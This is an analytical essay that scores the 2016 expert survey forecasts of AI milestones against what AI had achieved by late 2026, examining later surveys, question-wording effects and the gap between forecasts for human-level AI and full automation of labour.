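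Neither grader counted translation as done in 2023, although AI only had to match an untrained bilingual person. Language models have since improved enough to meet that standard for the major languages. The exact year is a matter of judgment because the task description covers "most types of text" and no single test does. It was probably within a year or two of the forecast.

### Speech and songs

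AI could transcribe speech about four years earlier than forecast. The forecast for reading aloud is harder to grade, because the task is to produce a recording that an expert listener can't tell from a voice actor's, and synthetic voices that fool ordinary listeners might not fool an expert.

AI has come close to producing a Top 40 song. "Rubberz", released under the name of the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin, had risen to number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart, by early August 2026. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot ...* (2026) sets out the evidence that the song came from a music generator called Treblo. The company's detector rated it "very likely Treblo", and a co-founder seemed to confirm it. The rapper and his producer had strongly denied using AI.

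The denial matters for grading because musicians have good reasons to hide their use of AI, so a machine-made Top 40 song could already exist without anyone having admitted it. The same is true of bestsellers. The survey question was also about a song "good enough" to reach the Top 40, and chart position depends on promotion and fame as well as quality. Mixmag's *AI generated track hits number 1 US Billboard singles chart* reported that an AI song had already topped one of Billboard's smaller charts in 2025. "Close" is a cautious grade, and a generous grader would choose "done".

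The survey's example of imitating a particular singer was a new song that experienced listeners can't tell from one by Taylor Swift. Mixmag also mentions a study in which 97% of people couldn't distinguish AI music from human music. That suggests the task may be feasible, but fooling a general audience with any song is easier than fooling people who know one singer's work well.

### Robots and games

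The forecasters did well on the 5-kilometre race against the fastest human runners, for which their middle answer was 2026. In April 2026, a humanoid robot won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, about six and a half minutes faster than the human world record, according to Associated Press' *Humanoid robot sprints to victory in Beijing, beating human half-marathon record* (2026). That pace covers 5 kilometres in just under 12 minutes, faster than any person has run the distance. Smithsonian Magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026) reports that the robot steered itself.

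A year earlier, the winner had taken two hours and 40 minutes, and only six of the 21 robots had finished, so someone grading the forecast in 2025 could reasonably have called it hopeless.

The researchers expected a robot to fold laundry as fast and as well as a typical shop employee in 2021, but this has still not quite happened. DeGeurin (2026), in *Robots are finally folding towels*, describes a robot from the French company Gobano that worked an 18-hour shift in an industrial laundry. It folded only towels, with a 99.5% success rate but at 68% of a human worker's output.

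Another robot has made progress with clothes, which are more varied. 周 (2026), in *狂叠近2000件衣服！华人博士造的机器人，这回真进家门干活了*, reported that Memo, a household robot from the American company Sunday, folded 1,860 items in 20 homes it had never encountered, working without remote control 99.8% of the time. A robot that combined Memo's range with a little more than Gobano's speed would probably pass. The survey asked whether one of the richest laboratories could build such a robot within a year, and the answer may well be yes.

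Lego had a date of 2026. Nobody has publicly shown a robot with ordinary, non-specialised hardware that can build any set from its instructions.

The difference between "feasible" and "done" matters most for games. AlphaStar came close to beating the best StarCraft players in 2019. It had a limit on how fast it could act, and it didn't meet the survey's requirement to play from a video of the screen. A serious attempt with current methods might well succeed, but laboratories have little reason to make one. The researchers gave Angry Birds the second-earliest date on the list, after poker, yet no published result shows AI beating the best human players. The game's simple controls and clear score suit the usual methods for training a machine to play games, so lack of interest is a better explanation than difficulty.

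In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 program beat the usual human benchmark on all 57 Atari games in the standard test set. There are hundreds of other Atari games, so whether AI has reached the "all Atari games" milestone depends on whether "all" means the test set or every game.

### Which fields came early and late

Levermore thought in 2023 that text and code had progressed faster than the researchers expected, and that games and robotics had progressed more slowly. The gap has widened since. AI has done nine of the 12 tasks in mathematics, code and text, but only three of the 11 in games and robotics. The two tasks whose forecasts were wrong by more than 20 years are both in mathematics, and AI did both earlier than forecast.

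One reason is that a single method, the large language model, can do many tasks that the survey listed separately. The researchers gave dates from 2021 to 2066 for answering questions, writing Python, writing essays and proving theorems. The same general-purpose models now do all four. This would have been hard to foresee in 2016, and averaging the forecasts would not have helped, because nearly everyone missed the same thing.

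The researchers also seem to have ranked tasks partly by how hard they are for people. They gave some of the latest dates to proving new theorems and writing bestsellers, which few people can do, and early dates to folding shirts and playing Angry Birds, which anyone can do. Roboticists have known for decades that this is a poor guide, because handling cloth is often harder for machines than doing algebra. The fashion for games in AI research may also have influenced the forecasts. The survey went out in May 2016, two months after DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. Games were then the best-known measure of progress in AI, but laboratories later turned to other work.

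### Scoring the ten-year forecasts

Ten years later, more of the forecast dates have passed, so the forecasts can be scored again. This rough calculation uses the table above and counts only the 15 tasks marked as done. Under Levermore's one-year rule, a task demonstrated by the middle of 2027 would still count, so the totals could rise a little.

| Chance given for ten years | Tasks | Done |
|---|---|---|
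| About 10% or less | 4 | 2 |
| 50% to 65% | 19 | 9 |
| 90% or more | 9 | 4 |

About half the tasks in every row are done, so the tasks the researchers were nearly sure of have been completed no more often than those they thought very unlikely. If the forecasts were any good at separating early tasks from late ones, the share would rise sharply from the first row to the last. The forecast total was not far off, since the researchers expected about 18 tasks to be done, and the current 15 could easily become 18 if some of the unclear ones count.

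The choice of median doesn't explain this. The combined curves from Grace and colleagues put 20 tasks within ten years and 12 later. AI has managed 10 of the 20 (50%) and 5 of the 12 (42%), and grading one or two tasks differently could remove that difference.

With Levermore's rounding rule, the ten-year Brier score is 0.33, clearly worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% for every task would get. How the 19 tasks in the middle row are judged doesn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from five tasks that the researchers were at least 90% sure of and that don't count as done: Angry Birds, StarCraft, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, telephone banking and laundry. If telephone banking and laundry count as feasible, the score falls to 0.28. If all five do, it falls to 0.20.

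The 2016 forecasts can look worse than an uninformed guess or fairly good, depending on what we assume a top laboratory could do if it tried, for example at Angry Birds. There is a fair case for judging several of these tasks leniently. But leniency improves the score mainly by excusing overconfident forecasts about games and chores, and it doesn't improve the score on the two mathematics forecasts. Anyone who had used the 2016 list to decide which kinds of work to prepare for first would have prepared for robots in clothes shops long before machines that prove theorems.

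## Why later surveys gave future dates for tasks already done

To keep its results comparable, AI Impacts asked about all 32 original tasks again in 2022 and 2023, including some that AI had since managed. The right answer for those tasks was zero years, but the median answer in 2022 was three to five years.

Alexander praised the 2016 forecasts, then noticed that later surveys gave future dates for tasks already done. The table shows the nine tasks he counted as done in his analysis of the 2022 survey. Each date is the median answer for when AI would have a 50% chance of managing the task, not a point on the combined curve.

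| Task | First done | Date given in 2016 | Date given in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2019 | 2027 |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes | 2021 | 2020 | 2025 |
| Write simple Python programs | 2021 | 2026 | 2025 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2022 | 2021 | 2027 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2022 | 2021 | 2026 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2022 | 2026 | 2027 |
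| Explain a machine's moves | 2022 | 2026 | 2031 |
| Answer questions without a definite answer | 2022 | 2026 | 2032 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2023 | 2025 |

In 2016, the median forecast was within about a year of the correct date for five of these nine tasks. The median forecast in 2022 was at least two years too late for all nine, even though forecasters had six more years of evidence.

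Poker is the clearest case. In 2019, a program called Pluribus beat leading professionals, including a World Series of Poker champion, and all three people who judged the tasks for Alexander agreed that this was good enough to count. Three years later, the median researcher thought AI would need another five years to manage the task.

Alexander adds that eight of the nine tasks fell outside the researchers' 90% range, meaning the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of AI managing them so early. This is less damning than it sounds, because if AI has already done a task, anyone who gives a future date for a 10% chance of success misses automatically. For those tasks, the statistic adds little beyond the fact that people didn't know AI had done them.

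The researchers also predicted the order of the tasks badly. They once again expected Angry Birds soonest. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI managed the tasks, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. With 32 tasks, a random order would reach 0.1 about three times in ten and 0.2 about one time in seven or eight, so the researchers' order may have been no better than chance.

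### Trick questions and the ChatGPT test

A researcher who is asked when AI will win at poker, and who remembers that it already has, may suspect that the question means something harder than it seems to, since nobody would ask about something that has already happened. Alexander takes this possibility seriously, though he points out that a few respondents did answer zero.

He tests this explanation with tasks AI had not yet done when the survey closed on 3 August 2022. ChatGPT came out less than four months later, and his judges ruled that it met five more of the milestones. Questions about these five couldn't have looked like trick questions, and the right answer was "almost immediately". The median answers were five, four, five, ten and nine years. The typical answer across all 32 tasks was five years, so the respondents didn't see that these five were closer than the rest.

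The error was slightly worse by the survey's own definition of "feasible", because a top laboratory could already have done in the summer anything ChatGPT did in November.

The test isn't perfect. The five figures match the five tasks that Alexander dates to 2022, but Levermore credited one of those, learning to sort long lists, to a specialised sorting program and not to a chatbot. On the other hand, Alexander could have added transcribing speech, which he counts as done in 2022 when he grades the 2016 survey but leaves out here. The median answer for that task was also five years, and OpenAI released its Whisper transcription program seven weeks after the survey closed.

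Something similar happened in 2019. Researchers surveyed for *Forecasting AI Progress* gave 2024 as the date for AI to beat professional testers at all Atari games. Five or six months later, DeepMind announced Agent57, which Zhang's team counted as meeting the milestone. The team had dropped the poker question because AI had already won at poker.

### Lenient graders and busy respondents

The judges may have been too generous in counting tasks as done. Grace and colleagues reprint the full description of the simplest question-answering task, which requires a machine to use the internet to answer "any" easily searchable question better than an expert with internet access. ChatGPT couldn't search the internet when it came out, and it often made things up. Another task is to explain a machine's moves in any computer game that machines play well, but Levermore counted that task as done after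 little more than a game of Scrabble with ChatGPT.

A strict grader might therefore say that AI first managed some of these tasks in 2024 or 2025, which would make 2027 a respectable forecast for answering factual questions. Stricter grading doesn't make the poker forecast look more accurate, and it does little for the forecasts of 2031 and 2032, since current models explain games and discuss unsettled questions well enough to satisfy most sceptics.

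Another excuse is that each respondent saw only four tasks, picked at random. A researcher who works on medical images may never have heard of the poker program Pluribus, and most of the people who gave dates for the poker task were probably not experts on poker programs. This makes the mistakes easier to forgive, but it also weakens the case for calling the medians expert forecasts.

Random assignment also helps explain the poor ordering. Nobody ranked the 32 tasks, so the order comes from comparing medians given by different groups of people, and in 2022 only about 45 people per task named years. If one group happened to be more optimistic than another, its tasks moved up the list even if they were no easier.

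The published combined dates have a further problem, which doesn't affect the median answers above. Someone who was asked for probabilities at 10, 20 and 50 years, and who knew that AI had already won at poker, could only answer 100% each time. Someone who expected the win in eight years would give the same answers. A curve fitted to those answers could reach 50% at almost any point in the first ten years.

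### Distances instead of dates

Even with these excuses, it is odd that so many people gave about the same answer for tasks that were done, nearly done and far from done. Alexander suggests that they weren't really thinking of dates. He starts from Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, the observation that people always seem to expect human-level AI in about 30 years. That is soon enough to interest an audience but too far off for anyone to ask which current research will get there, and the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

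Shorter forecasts for single tasks could work the same way. An expert who says "five years" may be conveying that the problem is hard, that people are making progress, and that the expert is neither a crank nor a pessimist. All of this was as true in 2022 as in 2016, so the expert would still say "five years" and the forecast date would move six years later.

A habit of giving the same number of years in every survey can look like foresight. Suppose researchers always say "six years" about a task that AI manages in 2023. Those who answer in 2016 predict 2022 and are only one year early, while those who answer in 2022 predict 2028 and are five years late, although they know just as much.

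The two surveys were six years apart, so comparing them can show whether researchers have in mind a fixed date or a fixed number of years from the present. A fixed date should change only if they learn something new, while a fixed number of years would make the forecast six years later. Alexander found that the forecast for the median task moved three years later, halfway between the two. The mean shift was only about one year, because the forecasts for three tasks moved much earlier: proving theorems by 29 years, the Putnam competition by 24 and writing a bestseller by 14.

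"Halfway" is a misleading summary, however, because few tasks moved by about three years. Eight moved one year later and ten moved five or six. Alexander doesn't split the tasks into groups, but the figures in his table differ sharply according to how far away a task seemed in 2016:

| Median answer in 2016 | Tasks | Typical change in the date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 13 | 5 years later |
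| Exactly 10 years | 15 | 1 year later |
| More than 10 years | 4 | 19 years earlier |

The tasks that seemed close in 2016 stayed about the same number of years away in later surveys. Forecasters had to move the dates for StarCraft, laundry and Angry Birds, which had passed by the summer of 2022 without AI managing the tasks. But they also moved the date for poker eight years later and the date for sorting images four and a half years later, even though AI had already done both.

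The forecasts for the 15 tasks with a 2016 median of exactly ten years look more like fixed dates, although this may be an effect of rounding. For eight of them, the median fell to exactly five years in 2022. A researcher who still expected a task to be done in 2026 would have said "four years" in 2022, and many people would round that to five. Others may have thought only that ten years now sounded too long. Three of the 15 tasks kept a median of ten years, which moved their forecast date from 2026 to 2032. One of these was the 5-kilometre race, for which the original date turned out to be right.

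Round numbers were even more common in 2022 than in 2016. The median answer was exactly five years for 16 of the 32 tasks and exactly ten for another six. The 16 include poker, which AI had already won; the Putnam competition, in which AI matched the best students three years later; and assembling any Lego set, which no robot has yet shown it can do. A forecaster with any real knowledge of these three tasks would not have given them the same date.

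The forecasts for the tasks that seemed most distant are the best evidence against the idea that respondents put tasks a fixed number of years away in every survey. Alexander writes that the 2016 respondents put hard-sounding tasks about 50 years away and that the 2022 respondents "did the same", but the longest 2022 answer in his own table is 15 years.

These large changes could partly be due to chance. According to the raw figures in *Forecasting AI Progress*, the 2016 medians for the Putnam and for theorems came from only 18 and 16 people. With groups that small, an unusually long median will tend to be followed by a shorter one, and an unusually short median by a longer one, regardless of what anyone has learned. That alone would produce some of the pattern in the table.

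But the answers for mathematics kept falling. Among people who named years, the median for the Putnam was 35 years in 2016, 12.5 in 2019 and 5 in 2022. For theorems it was 50, 20 and 15. One odd result in 2016 wouldn't explain the drops after 2019, so researchers probably did change their minds, and in the right direction. The answers for Angry Birds fell from four years to two in 2019 and were still two in 2022.

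### What changed after ChatGPT

The 2023 survey came about fourteen months after the 2022 survey. If researchers had still expected AI to need the same number of years to manage each task, the forecast dates would have moved a little over a year later. Instead, Grace and colleagues found that the combined date moved earlier for 21 of the 32 tasks and later for 11, with an average change of 1.0 year earlier. The average forecast number of years remaining therefore fell by more than two.

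ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys and are the obvious explanation. Grace and colleagues compared the surveys task by task, using only people who named years. Forecasts for seven tasks changed by a statistically significant amount, all towards shorter times. Six of these tasks involve language or video: transcribing speech, translating speech after learning from subtitled films, answering two kinds of open question, writing a bestseller and filming a scene from a new angle. ChatGPT is a less plausible explanation for the seventh, the 5-kilometre race. With 32 tests, one or two significant results would be likely by chance.

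Most dates were still later than in 2016. Grace and colleagues report that 15 of 18 tasks had moved later and three earlier. They describe these 18 as the tasks asked about in 2016, although that survey had 32. Using the smaller set doesn't seem to matter much, because in Alexander's table of median answers, 27 of the 32 tasks had later dates in 2022 than in 2016, almost the same proportion.

The combined forecast for general human-level AI moved the other way, from 45 years away in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. Platt's law therefore did not hold in these surveys for the kind of forecast that inspired it.

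A looser version of the idea fits better. Researchers seem to choose from a few familiar time spans, such as five or ten years, and keep giving the same one until something dramatic persuades them to shorten it. Their forecast dates then move later in quiet years and jump earlier after a surprise. This is a guess that three surveys can't confirm. If it is right, how accurate a survey looks depends heavily on how soon the next surprise follows it.

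### Asking the same people twice

Mostly different people answered each survey, which weakens all these comparisons. According to Alexander, only 45 of about 740 respondents in 2022 had also taken part in 2016. The later respondents may simply have been a different sort of researcher.

*Forecasting AI Progress* contains the most direct check. In 2019, Zhang's team wrote to all 352 people who had answered the 2016 survey, got 84 replies, and could match 49 people with their earlier forecasts of general human-level AI. The group's combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. It moved 14 years in little more than three, far more than it would have if people had kept forecasting the same number of years ahead.

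With so few people, the change isn't statistically significant, and the two groups moved in opposite directions. The 27 people who named years cut their median answer from 47 years to 40, which moved their date from 2063 to 2059. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of human-level AI within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. Neither a fixed date nor a fixed number of years away would explain both results.

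There is even less evidence for single tasks, because Zhang's team could compare forecasts from only 41 people, with fewer than ten pairs of answers for any one task. Across all tasks, the team found no significant change in the combined forecasts. In the raw answers of only those people who named years, the expected waits had grown longer, but the increase was barely significant.

A change in the question could explain that result. The 2016 survey asked when a task would be feasible, while the 2019 survey asked when it would be "achieved and made public". Someone whose opinion hadn't changed should have given a later date in 2019, to leave time for a laboratory to take an interest in the task and publish.

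Despite the harder question, new respondents in 2019 gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 tasks, including 2034 instead of 2059 for writing a bestseller. One possible reason is that people who gave probabilities in 2019 considered periods of 1, 5 and 10 years, rather than the 10, 20 and 50 used in 2016, which may have encouraged them to think of the near future. Zhang's team also used a different method to combine the answers, but they recalculated the 2016 dates with the same method.

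Forecast dates for tasks mostly moved earlier in one comparison with 2016 and mostly later in another. A shift of a few years between two surveys is evidence that experts have changed their minds only if the questions were the same.

### The tasks added in 2023

In 2023, Grace and colleagues added seven tasks, most of them closer to paid work than playing Angry Birds is. In each question, the machine must finish the job "without more input from humans" after getting a short description of it. The dates below are when the combined forecast reaches 50%, and the last column is a rough judgement of AI's progress on each task as of December 2026.

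| Task | 50% date | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments | By 2028 | Done |
| Fine-tune an open language model | By 2028 | Done |
| Find and patch a security flaw in a widely used program | By 2033 | Done |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2035 | Probably feasible |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new house | 2040 | Not shown |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | 2042 | Probably feasible |
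| Solve a long-unsolved mathematics problem | 2050 | Done in 2026, with human help |

The first two are now ordinary jobs for coding agents, language models that write and run programs on their own for hours at a time. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, and the task requires only raising its score on a chosen test. Both forecasts were a little late.

The forecast for security was further off. In August 2025, the American defence research agency DARPA held the final of a contest for systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The systems found and patched real flaws in open-source software as well as the ones the organisers had planted.

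The two research tasks are harder to grade. A replication has to meet the standards of an established reproducibility contest, and some machine-learning papers would be very expensive to repeat because of the computing time they need. A new paper has to be good enough for a leading conference. In 2025, reviewers accepted a paper written by a system from the company Sakana AI, but for a workshop, which is easier to get into than the main conference. AI has become much better at research since then. A top laboratory could probably meet the standard within a year if it tried, in which case the forecast of 2042 is about 15 years too late.

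Of the seven forecasts, only the one for house wiring still looks reasonable. A robot would have to work in an unfamiliar building, pull cable through walls and make safe connections, and nobody has shown one that can do the whole job.

The largest error is again in mathematics. The task is to solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize problems. The combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of doing this within 27 years. Respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it solved such a problem or proved publishable theorems, as Grace and colleagues remark, but so far the mathematics has come first.

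In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, the mathematics writer Kit Yates (2026) describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced on 20 November 2026 that he had proved the hypothesis with the help of the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of the prime numbers and is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

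Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, the same proof-checking language that Axiom used for the Putnam. Three days later, Innovation Insights published *AI-assisted proof of Riemann Hypothesis passes independent verification* (2026). No readable version of the proof exists. Romero says in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (2026) that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages.

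Whether this fulfils the forecast depends on the phrase "without more input from humans". *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying he found the proof "working with Claude". A professional mathematician working with a model presumably gives it more than a list of problems, so a strict grader should not count the Riemann hypothesis as a success for a machine working alone.

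The forecast was only about what is feasible, and solving any one problem on the list would satisfy it. The Riemann hypothesis isn't the only famous problem that AI helped to settle in 2026. A laboratory that had come this far with a mathematician's help is very unlikely to need another 24 years to succeed without that help. Even a grader who requires the AI to work without any human help should expect 2050 to be more than 20 years too late.

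AI researchers weren't the only people who missed how close this was. On the forecasting website Metaculus, 17 people had answered a similar question, *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), by June 2026, five months before the announcement. Their median forecast was December 2035. That question is stricter, since the system must work independently and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Checking and publication could easily add a year or two, but they don't explain the nine years between the announcement and the median forecast.

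## How the wording of the question moves the date

Even within one survey, the date depends on which of two questions people get. In 2016, researchers made forecasts about when a machine-made Top 40 song would be feasible. Half of them estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance, and their median answer was 10 years. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10 years, and their median answer was 27.5%.

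Researchers name the two wordings after what the questionnaire supplies. The fixed-probabilities wording gives chances and asks for years, while the fixed-years wording gives years and asks for chances. The gap between the answers looks like a framing effect, in which a change in wording that should make no difference changes the answers.

### Why the answers should match

Suppose a forecaster thinks a task has probability F(t) of being feasible within t years. The forecaster can be asked for the number of years at which the chance reaches 50%, which is the t where F(t) = 0.5, or for the chance within ten years, which is F(10). Both answers describe the same curve, so a forecaster with consistent views who puts the 50% point at ten years must also give a 50% chance for ten years.

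This also holds for the medians of whole groups. Anyone whose 50% date is within ten years must also give AI at least a 50% chance of managing the task within ten years, and the reverse is also true. So if half a group gives such a date, the same half must give such a chance. This doesn't depend on the shape of anyone's curve or on the gamma curves that analysts fit afterwards. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the two medians should agree apart from random variation.

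Asking people for a year and asking them for probabilities often lead to different dates. The table shows median answers from 2016, in years after the survey. The last column is a rough estimate of when the people who gave probabilities would have reached 50%, using straight lines between their three answers.

| Task | 50% date from people who named years | Chance within 10 years | Chance within 20 years | 50% date implied by the chances |
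|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe speech | 10 | 65% | 95% | Under 10 |
| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 95% | Under 10 |
| Provide telephone banking | 6 | 40% | 75% | 13 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 7 | 25% | 50% | 20 |
| Compose a Top 40 song | 10 | 27.5% | 50% | 20 |
| Beat the best at Go with human-sized practice | 8.5 | 10% | 25% | 41 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 35 | 5% | 20% | 50 |
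| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | 20% | Over 50 |

Depending on the wording of the question, a newspaper could have reported 2026 or 2036 for the pop song, and 2024 or 2057 for Go. People who gave probabilities gave 16 of the 32 tasks at least an even chance of being achieved within ten years, compared with 28 among people who named years.

### How consistent the effect is

AI Impacts wrote about the 2016 survey that people "consistently" give later forecasts when they supply probabilities for fixed years. It had seen the same pattern when it tested the questions on online workers. Grace and colleagues found that the fixed-years wording also produced "systematically later predictions" in 2022 and 2023. Levermore disagreed about individual tasks. In a footnote to *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, he compared the ten-year answers for a sample of ten tasks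 and found that the fixed-years wording gave later forecasts for five, the same forecasts for three and earlier ones for two.

One of his five is a mistake, because for transcribing speech the people who gave probabilities were more optimistic, at 65% against 50%. The corrected count is four later, three equal and three earlier, so the effect is hardly consistent.

Across all 32 tasks, however, the fixed-years forecast at ten years is later for 22, equal for five and earlier for four, with the Putnam too close to call. Where no median fell exactly on ten years, the count uses a straight line between the answers. If the wording made no difference, a split as uneven as 22 to 4 would turn up about once in 2,000 tries. Each person answered four questions, so the tasks aren't fully independent and the true odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

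Levermore's sample happened to miss the six tasks with the largest gaps, which include laundry, StarCraft and telephone banking. For these tasks, the people who named years said the chance would reach 90% in exactly ten years. The other group put the chance by then at between 40% and 70%.

Levermore also looked only at the ten-year mark. At twenty years, eight of his ten tasks have a later forecast under the fixed-years wording, including imitating Taylor Swift, which he had counted as an exception. Across the whole list, 26 tasks have a later forecast under that wording, and only transcription has a clearly earlier one. So the general pattern reported in the survey holds, though, as Levermore says, not for every task at every date.

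The effect is at least as large for general human-level AI, which the surveys call high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. In 2023, according to Grace and colleagues, people who named years forecast a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while people who gave probabilities forecast the same chance within 34. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups, whose answers would separately have given about 2040 and about 2057.

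The two groups can differ widely on when machines will take over an occupation, such as retail sales. Among people who gave probabilities, the median answer was a 50% chance by 2043. Adamczewski found that 85% of those who named years put the 50% point at 2043 or sooner, so the first group's median would have been an unusually late forecast in the second.

A later survey seems to be an exception. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024 when an AI system would be able to perceive and feel. They used both wordings, fitted a curve to each person's answers and found no significant difference between the wordings in the 50% dates (p = 0.88, meaning chance alone would usually produce a difference at least as large).

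But the raw answers differ at the far end. Researchers asked to name years put a 90% chance at 2100, while those asked for probabilities gave a 70% chance by that year. Members of the public put a 90% chance at 2075 when asked for years, but gave a 60% chance by 2100 when asked for probabilities. As in the AI Impacts surveys, asking for probabilities produced later forecasts, though the middle of the forecast hardly moved. This survey also used different years from the AI Impacts surveys (2024, 2034 and 2100), which may matter as much as whether people were asked for years or probabilities.

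### Possible causes

Nobody has established why the wordings produce different dates. One possible reason is that the fixed-probabilities wording implies that the task will become feasible at some point. With that wording, a person has to think of "never" and type it in, whereas someone asked for probabilities can enter low numbers. Dreksler and colleagues did not allow "never" as an answer, and they warn that this may have made the dates too early.

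The periods in the question may also serve as hints. A researcher who sees 10, 20 and 50 years may conclude that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait, and spread the probabilities over that whole range.

Some people probably also misread the fixed-years question. Suppose someone thinks a task has a 20% chance of becoming feasible in the first ten years, 30% in the next ten and 50% in the thirty after that. The correct cumulative answers are 20%, 50% and 100%. A person who enters 20%, 30% and 50% instead appears to expect the task to become feasible much later, and the researchers' checks could miss the mistake because the numbers still rise. This could explain part of the gap at 20 and 50 years, but not the gap at ten years for the pop song, since the first number is the same on either reading.

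Psychologists have found a similar effect in estimates of ordinary work. Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen report in *To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* that people tend to underestimate how long large jobs take and overestimate how long small ones take. The pattern reverses when people are asked how much they can do in a fixed time. Making a machine that writes hit songs is a large job, so it makes sense that people would name too short a time for it but be more cautious when asked what can happen in 20 or 50 years.

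The fit isn't perfect, because the same research suggests that people are too optimistic about short periods. The British Psychological Society concluded that splitting a software project into quick releases may encourage unrealistic plans for each one. If ten years feels short to an AI researcher, the fixed-years wording should have produced earlier dates over that period rather than later ones.

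### Which wording came closer

When Levermore scored the forecasts in 2023, he left out the fixed-years answers because none of their dates had arrived. The first date, ten years out, now has, so the following calculation compares the ten-year answers with the state of the 32 tasks in December 2026, as judged in "How the 2016 forecasts compare with what happened". People who gave probabilities answered for exactly ten years, so their medians need no adjustment. For people who named years, linear interpolation between their medians gives the ten-year probability, capped at 90%.

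| How the tasks are counted | Brier score, named years | Brier score, gave probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 15 tasks marked "done" count as feasible | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| The nine "unclear" tasks are left out | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| "Unclear" and "close" tasks count as feasible | 0.30 | 0.38 |

The more cautious group scores better than the other group under strict grading and worse under lenient grading. In every row, both groups score worse than a constant 50% forecast, which has a Brier score of 0.25.

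The totals also don't show clearly which wording produced more accurate forecasts. The fixed-years answers imply that about 13 tasks would be feasible by now, and the fixed-probabilities answers imply about 18. The actual total of 15 is slightly closer to 13, but it would be closer to 18 if one more task counted as done.

The wording changed how optimistic people were overall, but neither version helped them tell the early tasks from the late ones. Among people who gave probabilities, the 15 completed tasks had an average chance of 41% and the other 17 had 39%. Among people who named years, the averages were 57% and 58%.

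Research on forecasts in other subjects gives a mild reason to prefer asking people for values at fixed probabilities. Zhu, Petrov and colleagues (2024), in *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts*, had 1,147 people answer questions such as what the dollar would be worth in roubles on a certain day. In one format, people gave values for fixed probabilities from 5% to 95%, and in the other they divided 100% among fixed ranges of values. The correlation between a person's accuracy in the first forecasting survey and in the last was 0.58 with fixed probabilities and 0.26 with fixed ranges.

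Fixed probabilities therefore seem better for identifying good forecasters. But according to the study's preprint, they also confused more people, some of whom gave values that went down when they should have gone up. The result can't show which wording gives the right date on average, because a group can be consistently too early. Dividing 100% among ranges also differs from giving the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years.

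### Every task and every occupation

The largest gap in the surveys is between the forecasts for two descriptions of what looks like the same event. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, while full automation of labor (FAOL) applies the same standard to every occupation. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116, 69 years later. The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

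If anything, full automation of labor (FAOL) should be expected before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A job consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job, and some tasks may not belong to any job. Yet respondents put FAOL later whether they were asked for years or for probabilities. In Adamczewski's figures for 2023, the people who named years gave a median of 20 years until a 50% chance of HLMI and 70 years for FAOL. Among those who gave probabilities, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL.

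Depending on the definition and wording chosen, one can report from the same survey that the median researcher gives machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything within 20 years, or only a 10% chance within 50. Adamczewski found that the HLMI date has been reported far more widely than the FAOL date, so the public mostly sees the earlier one.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, and they hesitate to attribute all of it to framing because the questions differ in other ways. Only the HLMI question comes with an instruction to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire places this instruction before both the question about years and the one about probabilities. People answering about FAOL could allow for wars or other disasters.

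Disasters alone are unlikely to explain the gap between the forecasts for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In Adamczewski's table, the original method of combining answers gives FAOL a 20% chance by 2051 and HLMI slightly more than 50%. For disasters to account for the whole difference, researchers would have to think there was roughly a 60% chance of one that stopped AI from getting there by mid-century. Some may think so, but it would be strange if the average AI researcher did.

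The order of the questions is a more likely explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, people forecast the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last automated. In 2016, the median date for a 50% chance of automation was 100 years away for that job and 90 years away for FAOL. FAOL can't come before that job is automatable, so some people contradicted themselves or skipped a question, but the similar answers suggest that they based the FAOL date on the hardest job they could think of. People asked about "every task" would not have had such an example in mind.

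This doesn't explain everything either. In 2016, respondents expected the automation of AI researchers alone to take 50 years, longer than the 40 years for HLMI, even though they gave that answer before having to think of the hardest job. Perhaps "occupation" makes people think of physical work, responsibility and dealing with customers, and "task" of something one can test on a computer. If so, the two groups were partly forecasting different things, and neither was being inconsistent.

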